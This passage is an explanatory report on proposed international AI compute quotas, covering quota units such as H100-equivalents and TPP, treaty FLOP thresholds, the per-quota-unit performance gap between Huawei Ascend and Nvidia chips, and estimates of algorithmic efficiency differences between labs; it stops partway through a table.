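# Equal compute quotas and unequal capability: how chip and algorithm differences between states affect a uniform quota unit

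## What is a compute quota, and in what unit is it counted?

A compute quota is the amount of computing power that an agreement allows a state or firm to own or use for artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers who want governments to slow or restrain AI have drafted several international agreements that limit computing power. The simplest kind of quota would give every state the same limit in the same unit. States would still have unequal AI, because some have better chips, better software for running those chips, or developers who get a more capable system out of the same amount of arithmetic. The most important comparison is between the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers work. How much an equal quota favours one of them depends on what the quota counts.

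### Chips and training runs

Today's AI systems are neural networks, which use very large collections of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input (such as a question) into an output (such as an answer). A developer finds good values for the parameters by training the network, which means feeding in data, comparing the output with what it should have been, adjusting the parameters slightly, and repeating this an enormous number of times. One such process from start to finish is called a training run. Developers usually begin with a long run on general data (pre-training), then do shorter runs that fit the model to particular uses (post-training). Running the finished model is called inference, and it also takes computing power.

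Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). AI chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processors, Google's tensor processing units and Huawei's Ascend chips, do thousands of these operations at the same time. The Nvidia H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and training a large model still takes thousands of such chips weeks or months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training of V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (a 3 followed by 24 zeros). A single H100 running at full speed would need nearly a century to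 do that many operations.

### Why the proposals limit computing power

An agreement against dangerous AI would ideally limit what an AI system can do. But nobody can reliably tell what a model will be able to do until someone has trained it, and by then a dangerous model may already exist. A developer can, however, estimate the FLOP of a training run before it begins. This is the central argument of *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American research group for which Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty.

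Hardware also suits a treaty better than software. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, argues in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* that software costs next to nothing to copy and crosses borders in seconds, while chips are expensive and very hard to make. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that outsiders can detect large training runs by their power draw, that governments can deny chips to others through export controls and licences, and that regulators can count compute in FLOP. The supply chain is also narrow. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

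MIRI concedes that compute, counted in FLOP, is still only a rough measure of capability, and that a developer with better data and algorithms can beat a rival that used more FLOP. This weakness matters less in MIRI's plan because the treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, which a quota alone would not do.

### Owning and using, ceilings and shares

LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that "compute" can mean either hardware or the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. A quota can therefore limit the hardware a state owns, counted in chips or in their combined speed (FLOP/s), or the calculation it uses for training, counted in FLOP. A limit on ownership caps a stock, like a limit on the number of fishing boats, while a limit on use caps a flow, like a limit on the catch.

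Scher and colleagues use a limit on hardware (a stock) to enforce a limit on training compute (a flow). Their draft bans all parties from training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Because secret runs are hard to detect, it also requires any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Exceeding the training limit in secret on a smaller cluster would take impractically long.

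A ceiling on each run limits the size of a run but not how many runs a state can do, whereas a share of a capped total limits the state's compute overall. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 1,000 H100s about a month if they achieve 40 per cent of their peak speed. Under a ceiling of that size, a state with a thousand H100s could do one such run a month, and a state with a million could do a thousand. Under a share of a capped total, each state gets an amount, counted in chips or in FLOP a year, and divides it among as many runs as it likes. It could use the whole amount on one run unless a ceiling also applies.

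In everyday use, a quota is a share, but the numbers people have proposed are ceilings. Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed eight proposals in July 2026 and found caps on chip production in two. A production cap limits the total but does not necessarily divide it among states. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) lists "compute usage quotas" among the rules an agreement might contain. Koopmanschap and Barten's list of thresholds has no figure for any state's share, so a national quota would have to take its unit from the ceilings.

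### TPP and the H100-equivalent

Scher and colleagues count computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, which is 989 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 (a format that stores each number in 16 bits), or a Total Processing Performance of 15,824. Counting individual chips would not work, because one new chip can do the work of many old ones.

Total Processing Performance (TPP) is a measure from the American export rules on chips. The draft treaty has this formula for it:

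TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can do in a second at its peak. Each step is one multiplication plus one addition, hence the 2. The draft counts only "non-sparse" speed, which leaves out a shortcut by which some chips skip over zeros. For the H100, 2 × MacTOPS comes to 989, and 989 × 16 bits = 15,824. (Confusingly, the same number turns up in the draft as the combined speed of 16 H100s in trillions of FLOP/s. That is also 989 × 16, but there the 16 are chips.)

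The formula includes bit length because chips process shorter numbers faster. An H100, for example, processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Multiplying speed by bit length therefore gives about the same TPP in either format, so an owner cannot make a cluster look smaller by quoting its speed in a different format.

The draft has a different rule for the FLOP of a training run. The developer counts either the FP16 equivalent of the operations or the operations in the format actually used, whichever is higher. Suppose the conversion goes by bit length, as in TPP. If a developer does 10²⁴ operations on 8-bit numbers, the FP16 equivalent is half of that, so the full 10²⁴ counts. If the numbers are 32-bit, the FP16 equivalent is double, so 2 × 10²⁴ counts. Using 8-bit numbers therefore doesn't lower the count under a limit on FLOP used, but under a limit on chips owned it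 lets developers who can train well with them do twice as many operations on the same H100-equivalents.

The unit counts speed rather than memory, even though a chip needs memory to hold the model and must move numbers in and out of it quickly. Scher and colleagues accept that memory matters but judge, without giving figures, that it matters less than operations per second. They also note that there is precedent for using the H100 as a unit. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue on more practical grounds that memory traffic and the links between chips affect how much of its peak speed a cluster can use, but that these measures are complicated and vary from system to system, so they are better suited to a secondary check than to the main trigger.

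The MIRI draft uses memory only to decide which clusters are monitored, and memory doesn't affect how many H100-equivalents a chip counts for. A cluster is monitored if it exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory (1,280 gigabytes). If a chip has half the speed of an H100 and the same 80 gigabytes of memory, an unmonitored cluster could hold 32 of them under the speed test alone, but the memory test lowers the limit to 16. The aim is to stop people from spreading an illegal run over many small clusters.

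### The proposed thresholds

Four of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey give numerical thresholds. The other four deal mainly with verification and leave the threshold open. The survey separates strict thresholds, above which an activity is forbidden, from regulated ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Its table also includes *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues.

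| Proposal | Training run forbidden above | Speed forbidden above | Training run regulated above | Speed regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (post-training: 10²³) | – | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
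| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

In Keep the Future Human's *Example implementation of a gate closure*, Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s applies to inference, or how fast a finished model may run, so a state could own any number of chips and comply. Al Ramiah and colleagues, including Koopmanschap, give 10²⁵ as an example of a ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny, but the survey Koopmanschap later co-wrote classes it as a prohibition.

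The ceilings on a single run differ by a factor of 1,000. MIRI deliberately set its ceiling low, below the compute DeepSeek used for V3. Nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous system would take, so MIRI prefers to err on the side of caution, and it expects algorithms to improve before any treaty takes effect. Low ceilings are harder to enforce, however. MIRI acknowledges that 100,000 chips doing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips doing a run of 10²⁴. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that inspectors with satellite images could find most undisguised sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets much harder below this size.

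No agreement between states currently caps compute. Existing legal thresholds trigger duties but do not forbid anything. Under the European Union's AI Act, as Ansari describes it, a developer who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must assess and reduce its risks and report serious incidents. An American executive order of 2023 required developers to report large training runs, but a later order revoked it in January 2025. In April 2026, Ansari described the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. The United States and China have since agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), but neither limits chips or FLOP.

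### From chips to effective compute

Two multiplications lead from a stock of chips to a capable model:

chips × peak speed × utilisation × time = FLOP used

FLOP used × algorithmic efficiency = effective compute

The first factor is the number of chips used in the run. Peak speed is the number of operations each chip could perform per second if it never had to wait for data. A count of H100-equivalents measures the product of these two factors. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real workload achieves. It stays well below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, though good software can shorten the wait. Time is the length of the run in seconds.

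For example, 1,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation perform 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. Halving the utilisation would halve the total. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach the 10²⁴ ceiling, using the same formula with 100 per cent utilisation. At 40 per cent, the run would take five years, so MIRI's figure is the shortest time in which someone evading the limit could reach the ceiling with those chips and 16-bit numbers.

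Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer obtains from a given number of FLOP. Effective compute is the number of FLOP adjusted for this efficiency, relative to a fixed reference such as the best methods of a chosen year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the FLOP needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. Progress also comes in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the FLOP needed by a factor of 7.2. A developer whose methods are one year of average progress ahead of the reference would turn the 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of the example into an effective compute of about 10²⁵. At that pace, a little over six years of progress would make up the factor of 1,000 between the lowest and the highest ceiling in the table. MIRI thinks the recent pace is much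 faster.

Where a limit applies in this chain determines which differences between states remain. An ownership quota caps chips times peak speed, and leaves utilisation and running time to the holder. A limit on FLOP used caps the product of all four. A state whose chips spend more time waiting can still reach the same figure if it has more chips or more weeks. Neither kind of limit restricts algorithmic efficiency.

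## How much does a Huawei Ascend cluster deliver per quota unit, compared with Nvidia?

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and they are much slower than Nvidia's. The research group Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the peak speed of Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, when both work on 4-bit numbers. A quota counted in H100-equivalents corrects for most of this difference, because a slower chip uses up less of the quota and a state with Ascends can therefore own more chips.

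The quota does not correct for differences in how much work the same peak speed delivers. That difference, the per-unit gap, is a ratio:

per-unit gap = work done per H100-equivalent of Nvidia chips ÷ work done per H100-equivalent of Ascends

If the ratio is 2, a state with Ascends gets half as much from an equal quota as a state with Nvidia chips. If the ratio is below 1, it gets more.

### The chips on paper

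Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, joins two pieces of silicon (dies) in one package. It handles 16-bit floating-point numbers (FP16) but has no fast mode for 8-bit ones (FP8). The Ascend 950, in production since early 2026, handles both FP8 and the 4-bit format, FP4. Huawei sells it in two versions with the same basic die. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and suits prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. The 950DT has faster memory and suits training and decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer piece by piece.

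The table combines Huawei's specifications with figures from Epoch AI and *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). It lists the peak speed of the fastest version of each chip, in trillions of operations per second.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 752 | 486 | 547 | 989 | 2,500 |
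| FP8 speed | none | 919 | 1,034 | 1,979 | about 5,000 |
| FP4 speed | none | 1,784 | 2,007 | none | 13,500 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Memory (GB) | 128 | 128 | 144 | 80 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 3.35 | 8.0 |
| Bandwidth per H100-equivalent (TB/s) | 4.2 | 3.4 | 7.7 | 3.35 | 3.2 |
| Link to other chips, one direction (TB/s) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
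| Power (W) | 700 | under 600 | – | 700 | 1,200 |

The H100-equivalents follow Epoch AI's method, which divides a chip's FP8 speed by that of the H100. Epoch AI uses FP16 speeds for the Ascend 910C, which doesn't support FP8. A quota of 1,000 H100-equivalents would let a state own about 1,315 Ascend 910Cs, 1,910 Ascend 950DTs or 400 Nvidia B300s.

Ascends need more electricity than Nvidia chips for the same peak speed. By the figures in the table, 1,000 H100-equivalents of 910Cs draw about 920 kilowatts, compared with 475 for B300s. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, found that Huawei's complete system uses 2.5 times as much power per operation as one built from Nvidia's GB200. They argue that this matters little in China, which has plenty of electricity and few advanced chips. The extra electricity raises the cost of using a quota but doesn't change the amount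 of work the quota allows.

The two companies also count peak speed slightly differently. An AI chip does most of its arithmetic in matrix units, built for multiplying large tables of numbers, and the rest in smaller vector units. Nvidia's 989 trillion covers only the matrix units. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Huawei did the same for the original Ascend 910 but began to include the vector units with the 910B. Including them would have raised the original chip's figure from 320 to 340 trillion operations per second, or about 6 per cent. Huawei's figures for the 950PR fit the same practice. They match a total of 433 trillion from the matrix units in FP16, doubling each time the number length halves, plus a constant 53 trillion from the vector units. The vector units therefore supply about 11 per cent of the chip's peak in FP16 and 6 per cent in FP8. Unless an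 agreement specified which units count, Ascends would use up slightly more of a quota than their matrix speed warrants.

### Why large training runs fall short of peak speed

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers split it over hundreds or thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes in detail what takes up time on Huawei hardware. The institute's engineers post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 910Cs. They reached a utilisation of 11.67 per cent with openly available software, and 34.22 per cent after reworking it.

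Some of the loss came from kernels, the small programs that carry out single steps of the calculation on a chip. The kernels that multiply matrices in the model's expert layers kept the matrix units busy about 95 per cent of the time. But V4-Pro has an unusual kind of attention, the part of a model that relates the pieces of a text to each other. The kernel for training this attention took up 17 per cent of all calculation time, yet it did arithmetic for less than 10 per cent of the time it ran. Otherwise it moved data or worked out which data to fetch. Each training step also launched more than 200,000 kernels, many of which did little except copy numbers or change their format.

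Memory was another constraint. The 910C's software treats each of the two dies as a separate processor with 64 GB of memory. To fit the model, the engineers at first had to split individual layers over four processors, which then repeatedly had to combine their partial results. They freed up memory by moving some data to the host computer while the chip was working on something else, and by changing how they divided the model. They could then split the attention layers over two processors instead of four.

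Networking took even more time, about half of the processors' total in the institute's profile of a training step. Nearly half of that communication time went on combining partial results within layers and between copies of the model. Another 37 per cent went on passing results from one group of layers to the next, much of it spent waiting for a slower group to finish. Traffic between the model's experts, which engineers often worry about most, took only 14.5 per cent because Huawei's system has fast links.

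Those links are one of Huawei's strengths. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 910Cs so that any chip can reach any other at full speed, whereas Nvidia's comparable system connects 72 chips. Nvidia's chips have about a ninth as much bandwidth outside such a group as inside it. Huawei's newer system connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950s, but Epoch AI notes that distant chips have to share parts of the network. The 1 TB/s in the table is therefore the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and the rate between two distant chips may be lower. The performance of a large run then depends on how well the software keeps heavy traffic between neighbouring chips.

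A run also stops when a chip, cable or server fails, and has to restart from the last saved copy of the model. While training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. An Ascend cluster with the same peak speed has more chips that can fail, and many more optical connections. According to Patel and colleagues, one CloudMatrix contains 6,912 optical transceivers. Nvidia announced a 256-chip system of similar design in 2022 but never produced it, because it was too expensive and unreliable and used too much power. Published utilisation figures usually cover only the time when a run is making progress, so they leave out the time lost to failures.

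Software affects all of these losses. Nvidia's platform, CUDA, is more than a decade older than Huawei's, CANN. Blablová and Rahman wrote in 2025 that developers often described CANN as unstable and poorly documented, with frequent crashes, and that Huawei sent engineers to major customers to help move their code from CUDA. Many Chinese teams therefore used Ascends for inference and saved their Nvidia chips for training. Leading AI companies have also helped improve CUDA for years by finding bottlenecks, which Nvidia then removes. Epoch AI expects that Chinese developers could do the same for CANN, since export controls push them towards Ascends, but it considers CANN still years behind.

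The newest Ascend, the 950, makes the move from Nvidia easier because it supports the programming style that CUDA uses, while earlier Ascends required a different one. Wccftech quotes a Reuters report that Chinese technology firms planned to use the 950PR more widely than earlier chips, partly because it is more compatible with CUDA. AI may also reduce the advantage of long experience. The Shenzhen engineers built an AI agent that rewrites slow Ascend kernels, tests them on the chip and keeps the improvements, although they note that AI models have been trained on far less code for Ascends than for CUDA.

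### What utilisation have Ascend training runs reached?

Huawei has trained its own Pangu models on Ascends and published technical reports about them. A fair comparison needs Nvidia training runs for models of similar design. A dense model uses every parameter to process each piece of text, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its parts (the experts), which saves arithmetic but requires more communication and usually lowers utilisation.

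| Run | Design | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra (Huawei, 2025) | dense, 135 billion parameters | 8,192 Ascends | over 50% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | dense, 405 billion | up to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei, 2025) | mixture of experts, 718 billion | about 6,000 Ascends | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, post-training (Shenzhen, 2026) | mixture of experts, 1.6 trillion | Ascend 910Cs | 34% |
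| DeepSeek V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | mixture of experts, 671 billion | 2,048 Nvidia H800s | about 32% |

The figure for V3 follows from DeepSeek's published numbers. V3's main training run took 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same peak speed as the H100 but slower links. At full FP16 speed, the chips would have performed 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, and training V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴.

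These figures show almost no per-unit gap in training. Ascends did better than H100s on dense models and about as well as H800s on mixtures of experts. But the comparison is skewed in Huawei's favour. The developers measured their own runs and had an incentive to publish their best results. Pangu Ultra is a smaller model than Llama 3.1 and was trained on half as many chips, which makes high utilisation easier. V3 was trained on chips whose links Nvidia had slowed down to comply with export rules, so an American developer with unrestricted chips should do better. None of the Ascend runs in the table used more than about 8,000 chips, while leading developers use hundreds of thousands, according to Blablová and Rahman.

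Published figures also leave out runs that failed. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascends and could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent in its own engineers, so the H100-equivalents DeepSeek had in Ascends contributed nothing to training that model. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI gives this account secondhand and without technical details, so it is hard to tell whether the chips, the network or Huawei's CANN software caused the failure.

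Training on Chinese chips has progressed since then. In June 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reported a Shenzhen government announcement that a cluster of 1,000 910Cs had post-trained V4-Pro, adjusting all of its parameters. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) described this as a major step but added that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training. A post-training run is a weaker test of reliability than a long pre-training run. The Chinese company Meituan makes a larger claim, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham) leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

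The research firm SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about Huawei's software than Epoch AI. In June, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) found in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that only CANN and CUDA could run DeepSeek V4 properly on the day of its release. A year earlier, only CUDA had managed this with DeepSeek's models. In October, Shan and Patel (2026) benchmarked the 950PR's arithmetic and memory in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. They also examined the Ascend versions of six software tools that DeepSeek had just released, including its libraries for matrix multiplication and for communication between experts. They call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027.

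The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because SemiAnalysis mostly tested inference, which needs fewer chips at once and recovers more easily from a failure, while Epoch AI's main example is a failed training run. DeepSeek already serves some of its users from Ascends, and in December 2026 it released the code it uses to do so, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The best test for training will be DeepSeek's next model, which the company plans to train mainly on the Ascend 950, according to Li (2026) in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*.

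Any measured gap can change quickly because software changes quickly. Shan and colleagues found that a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD ran DeepSeek V4 more than 100 times faster less than five weeks after the first, barely usable version of the software. Even on Nvidia's B200, where the software worked from the start, output per megawatt rose by about 1.7 times in six weeks. These gains came without any change in the chips or their count in H100-equivalents.

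### DeepSeek's finding that a 910C reaches 60 per cent of an H100

The most widely repeated comparison of the two companies' chips is that Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60 per cent of the inference performance of Nvidia's H100. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* attributes this figure to researchers from DeepSeek. The article doesn't specify the model, workload or number format, or whether the 60 per cent is relative to the H100's peak speed or to the speed it reached in a test.

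Blablová and Rahman assume that the 60 per cent refers to the H100's peak of 989 trillion operations per second. The 910C would then have reached 593 trillion, or 79 per cent of its own peak of 752 trillion. That is a higher share than the H100 achieved in SemiAnalysis tests they also cite, where it reached 700 to 750 trillion in plain matrix multiplication, or 71 to 76 per cent of its peak. If the 60 per cent refers to this measured speed instead, the 910C reached 420 to 450 trillion, or 56 to 60 per cent of its peak.

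| The 60% refers to | Speed of the 910C | Share of its own peak | Per-unit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| the H100's peak speed | 593 | 79% | 0.90–0.96 |
| the H100's measured speed | 420–450 | 56–60% | 1.27 |

The last column adjusts for the 910C counting as 0.76 of an H100. A chip that does 60 per cent of the work for 76 per cent of the quota delivers 79 per cent as much per unit, a gap of 1.27. This is the more likely reading of the 60 per cent figure, since people who test two chips normally compare the two results. The finding thus suggests a modest disadvantage per unit, much smaller than "60 per cent of an H100" sounds. It does not cover training, where the same article calls the long-term reliability of Chinese chips a critical weakness.

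### Number formats

The 910C receives full credit in H100-equivalents for its FP16 speed, but it lacks FP8, so it can't run faster when a calculation needs only 8-bit precision. One H100-equivalent of 910Cs peaks at 989 trillion operations per second, while an H100 reaches 1,979 trillion in FP8. For work that suits FP8, the H100 can therefore deliver up to twice as much per quota unit, before any difference in utilisation.

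Nvidia's advantage from FP8 is smaller in practice, because developers keep some steps in longer formats and FP8 does not shorten the time that chips spend waiting for each other. DeepSeek used FP8 for most of the multiplications in V3 and still achieved only about a third of the H800's FP16 peak. For inference, the 910C also has fast arithmetic for 8-bit whole numbers, which can sometimes replace FP8.

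The Ascend 950 supports FP8, which removes this disadvantage, but a similar one appears with FP4. An H100-equivalent of B300s does about 5,300 trillion FP4 operations per second, about 1.4 times as many as the 3,800 trillion from an H100-equivalent of 950DTs. This already matters for inference, because DeepSeek released V4-Pro in a mixture of FP4 and FP8, according to Shan and colleagues. An agreement could instead count each chip in whichever format gives the highest Total Processing Performance. A B300 would then count as 3.4 H100-equivalents instead of 2.5, and most of the FP4 gap would disappear.

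### Memory bandwidth

Because the unit leaves out memory, it can also favour Huawei. The time for a task is at least the larger of two amounts, one for the arithmetic and one for fetching data from memory:

time ≥ max (operations ÷ peak speed, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Whether arithmetic or memory limits a chip's speed depends on how many operations it does with each byte it fetches. An Nvidia H100 working in FP8 needs about 590 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy (1,979 TFLOP/s ÷ 3.35 TB/s), while Huawei's 950DT needs about 260 (1,034 TFLOP/s ÷ 4 TB/s). Below that ratio, a chip's arithmetic units are idle part of the time because data doesn't arrive from memory fast enough.

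Decode often involves few operations per byte read from memory. To write the next piece of an answer, the chip reads the model's parameters and does one multiplication and one addition with each for each user, and a single reading can serve many users. If each parameter takes up one byte and 64 users share the chip, it does 128 operations per byte (ignoring the memory that each user's conversation requires). Memory bandwidth then limits both chips. An H100, with 3.35 TB/s of bandwidth, does about 430 trillion operations per second, and an H100-equivalent of 950DTs, with 7.7 TB/s, does about 980 trillion. The per-unit gap is 0.44, so on paper the Ascends do more than twice as much with the same quota. With 1,000 users sharing each chip, arithmetic would limit both and the advantage would disappear.

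Huawei's bandwidth advantage depends heavily on the chip. The 910C has about a quarter more bandwidth per quota unit than the H100, and the 950PR has almost exactly as much as the H100. Nvidia's H20 also has this advantage. Nvidia slowed it down to stay below the thresholds for exports to China, so it does only 148 trillion FP16 operations per second but has 4 TB/s of bandwidth. That comes to about 27 TB/s per H100-equivalent, more than three times as much as the 950DT. If a quota counted only peak speed, every state would have a reason to buy chips like this for inference.

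### How Huawei's plans could change the gap by 2030

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's chips to go from about 7 times as fast as Huawei's at FP4 to 17.5 times as fast in 2027, as Nvidia moves to its Rubin chips. It expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Measuring quotas in H100-equivalents would correct for the difference in speed, but not for the effects of using many more chips. To fill a quota of 100,000 H100-equivalents, a state would need about 11,000 Rubins or 190,000 of Huawei's 950DTs. The larger cluster has more connections that can cause delays and more parts that can fail. A growing gap in speed per chip can therefore widen the gap in performance per quota unit in the largest training runs, though Huawei's larger connected systems are meant to limit this.

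In inference, the trend could run the other way. Huawei plans for its Ascend 970, due in 2028, to have 14.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth and four times the arithmetic speed of the 950. That would be about 7 TB/s per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's Rubin has 22 TB/s, but its peak arithmetic speed is so high that this amounts to only 2.5 TB/s per H100-equivalent. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has brought its next chips forward by several quarters and that the 960PR will have twice the expected speed in FP4, a low-precision number format.

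These plans depend on Huawei getting enough fast memory and packaging larger chips without too many defects. Huawei also plans to put more computing power into each chip by stacking layers of logic, but not in the Ascend line until 2030.

### A range for the per-unit gap

For training on 910Cs, a gap between 1 and 2 fits the evidence. The lower end assumes that Huawei's published utilisation figures are typical and that FP8 helps Nvidia as little as it seems to have helped with V3. The upper end assumes that an American developer uses FP8 well on unrestricted chips and that Ascend runs lose more time to failures. A reasonable guess is around 1.3 to 1.5, but no one has published a test of the same training run on both companies' chips. The range assumes a team that knows Ascends well. The Shenzhen engineers started at a third of the utilisation they eventually reached, so a less experienced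 team could face a gap of 3 or more, and DeepSeek's attempt with R2 produced no model. FP8 should help the 950DT, which is still unproven in large training runs.

For inference, an Ascend cluster delivers about 0.5 to 2 times as much per quota unit as an Nvidia cluster, depending on the task. When arithmetic is the limit, Nvidia delivers about 1.3 times as much as Ascend on the likelier reading of DeepSeek's test, and up to twice as much if the work suits FP8 and the Ascends are 910Cs. When memory is the limit, Huawei's 950DT could deliver about twice as much per unit as an H100 or B300, provided that Huawei's CANN software uses the available bandwidth about as well as Nvidia's CUDA does.

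## How far apart are leading and lagging labs in what they get from the same compute?

Algorithmic efficiency differs between developers, because some have a better network design, cleaner training data or better training settings. The efficiency multiplier measures this difference:

efficiency multiplier = FLOP the laggard needs ÷ FLOP the leader needs, for the same capability

Researchers measure capability by scores on standard tests called benchmarks. If the multiplier is 3, the lagging lab needs three times as many FLOP to match the leading lab's score.

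*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) makes this comparison for two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher, although Alibaba trained it with roughly a tenth of the compute. Alibaba's older methods therefore had a multiplier of about 10 relative to its newer ones. The newer model is still more expensive to use, because it costs about the same per token but writes much longer answers.

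The same comparison is rarely possible between the best American and Chinese labs, because the leading American labs don't publish their training FLOP. Researchers can instead compare them indirectly by estimating how much the FLOP needed for a given capability fall each year, measuring how many months one side is behind, and combining the two numbers.

### How fast do training methods improve?

According to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3× to 60× a year. The lower figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which MIRI's draft treaty relies on. That study used data on 230 language models, most of them from between 2012 and 2023, to fit an equation that predicts how well a model guesses the next word, given the model's size, amount of training text and year of release. Later models did better at the same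 size and with the same amount of text, an improvement equivalent to cutting the FLOP needed for pre-training to a third each year.

The equation assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, now calls this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and cites a critic's calculation that true growth could be as much as nine times slower. The assumption is especially awkward for a comparison between states, because it rules out differences in their methods, which are what the comparison is about.

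Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, including models that had never taken the same test. They then related capability to compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is the model's capability and F is its training FLOP. The constant k measures how much capability rises with more compute, and b measures how good the developer's methods are. To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since Meta used the same methods for all the models in a generation. On average, k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the FLOP needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. This result depends heavily on k. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone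 gives 4× a year, and estimating it from Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×. The full range is 1× to 50×.

The highest estimate is Scher's. For each of a series of score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher drew a trend line through the lowest amounts of compute that models had used to reach that level over time. The compute needed falls by 16× a year on the median line and by almost 60× on a weighted average of all the lines. Individual lines range from 2× to 30,000×, partly because a single inefficient model can distort them. For example, xAI's Grok 3 set the starting point for one level, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level a week later with far less compute, although nobody had discovered a tenfold improvement in that week. Scher's best guess is 20×, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between 2× and 200×.

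Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments instead of comparing released models. They trained small models with and without particular improvements, measured the compute saved, and extrapolated the savings to the larger models of 2023. They estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360× from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.1× a year, compared with 22,000× in the older study.

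| Source | Evidence | Yearly fall in FLOP needed |
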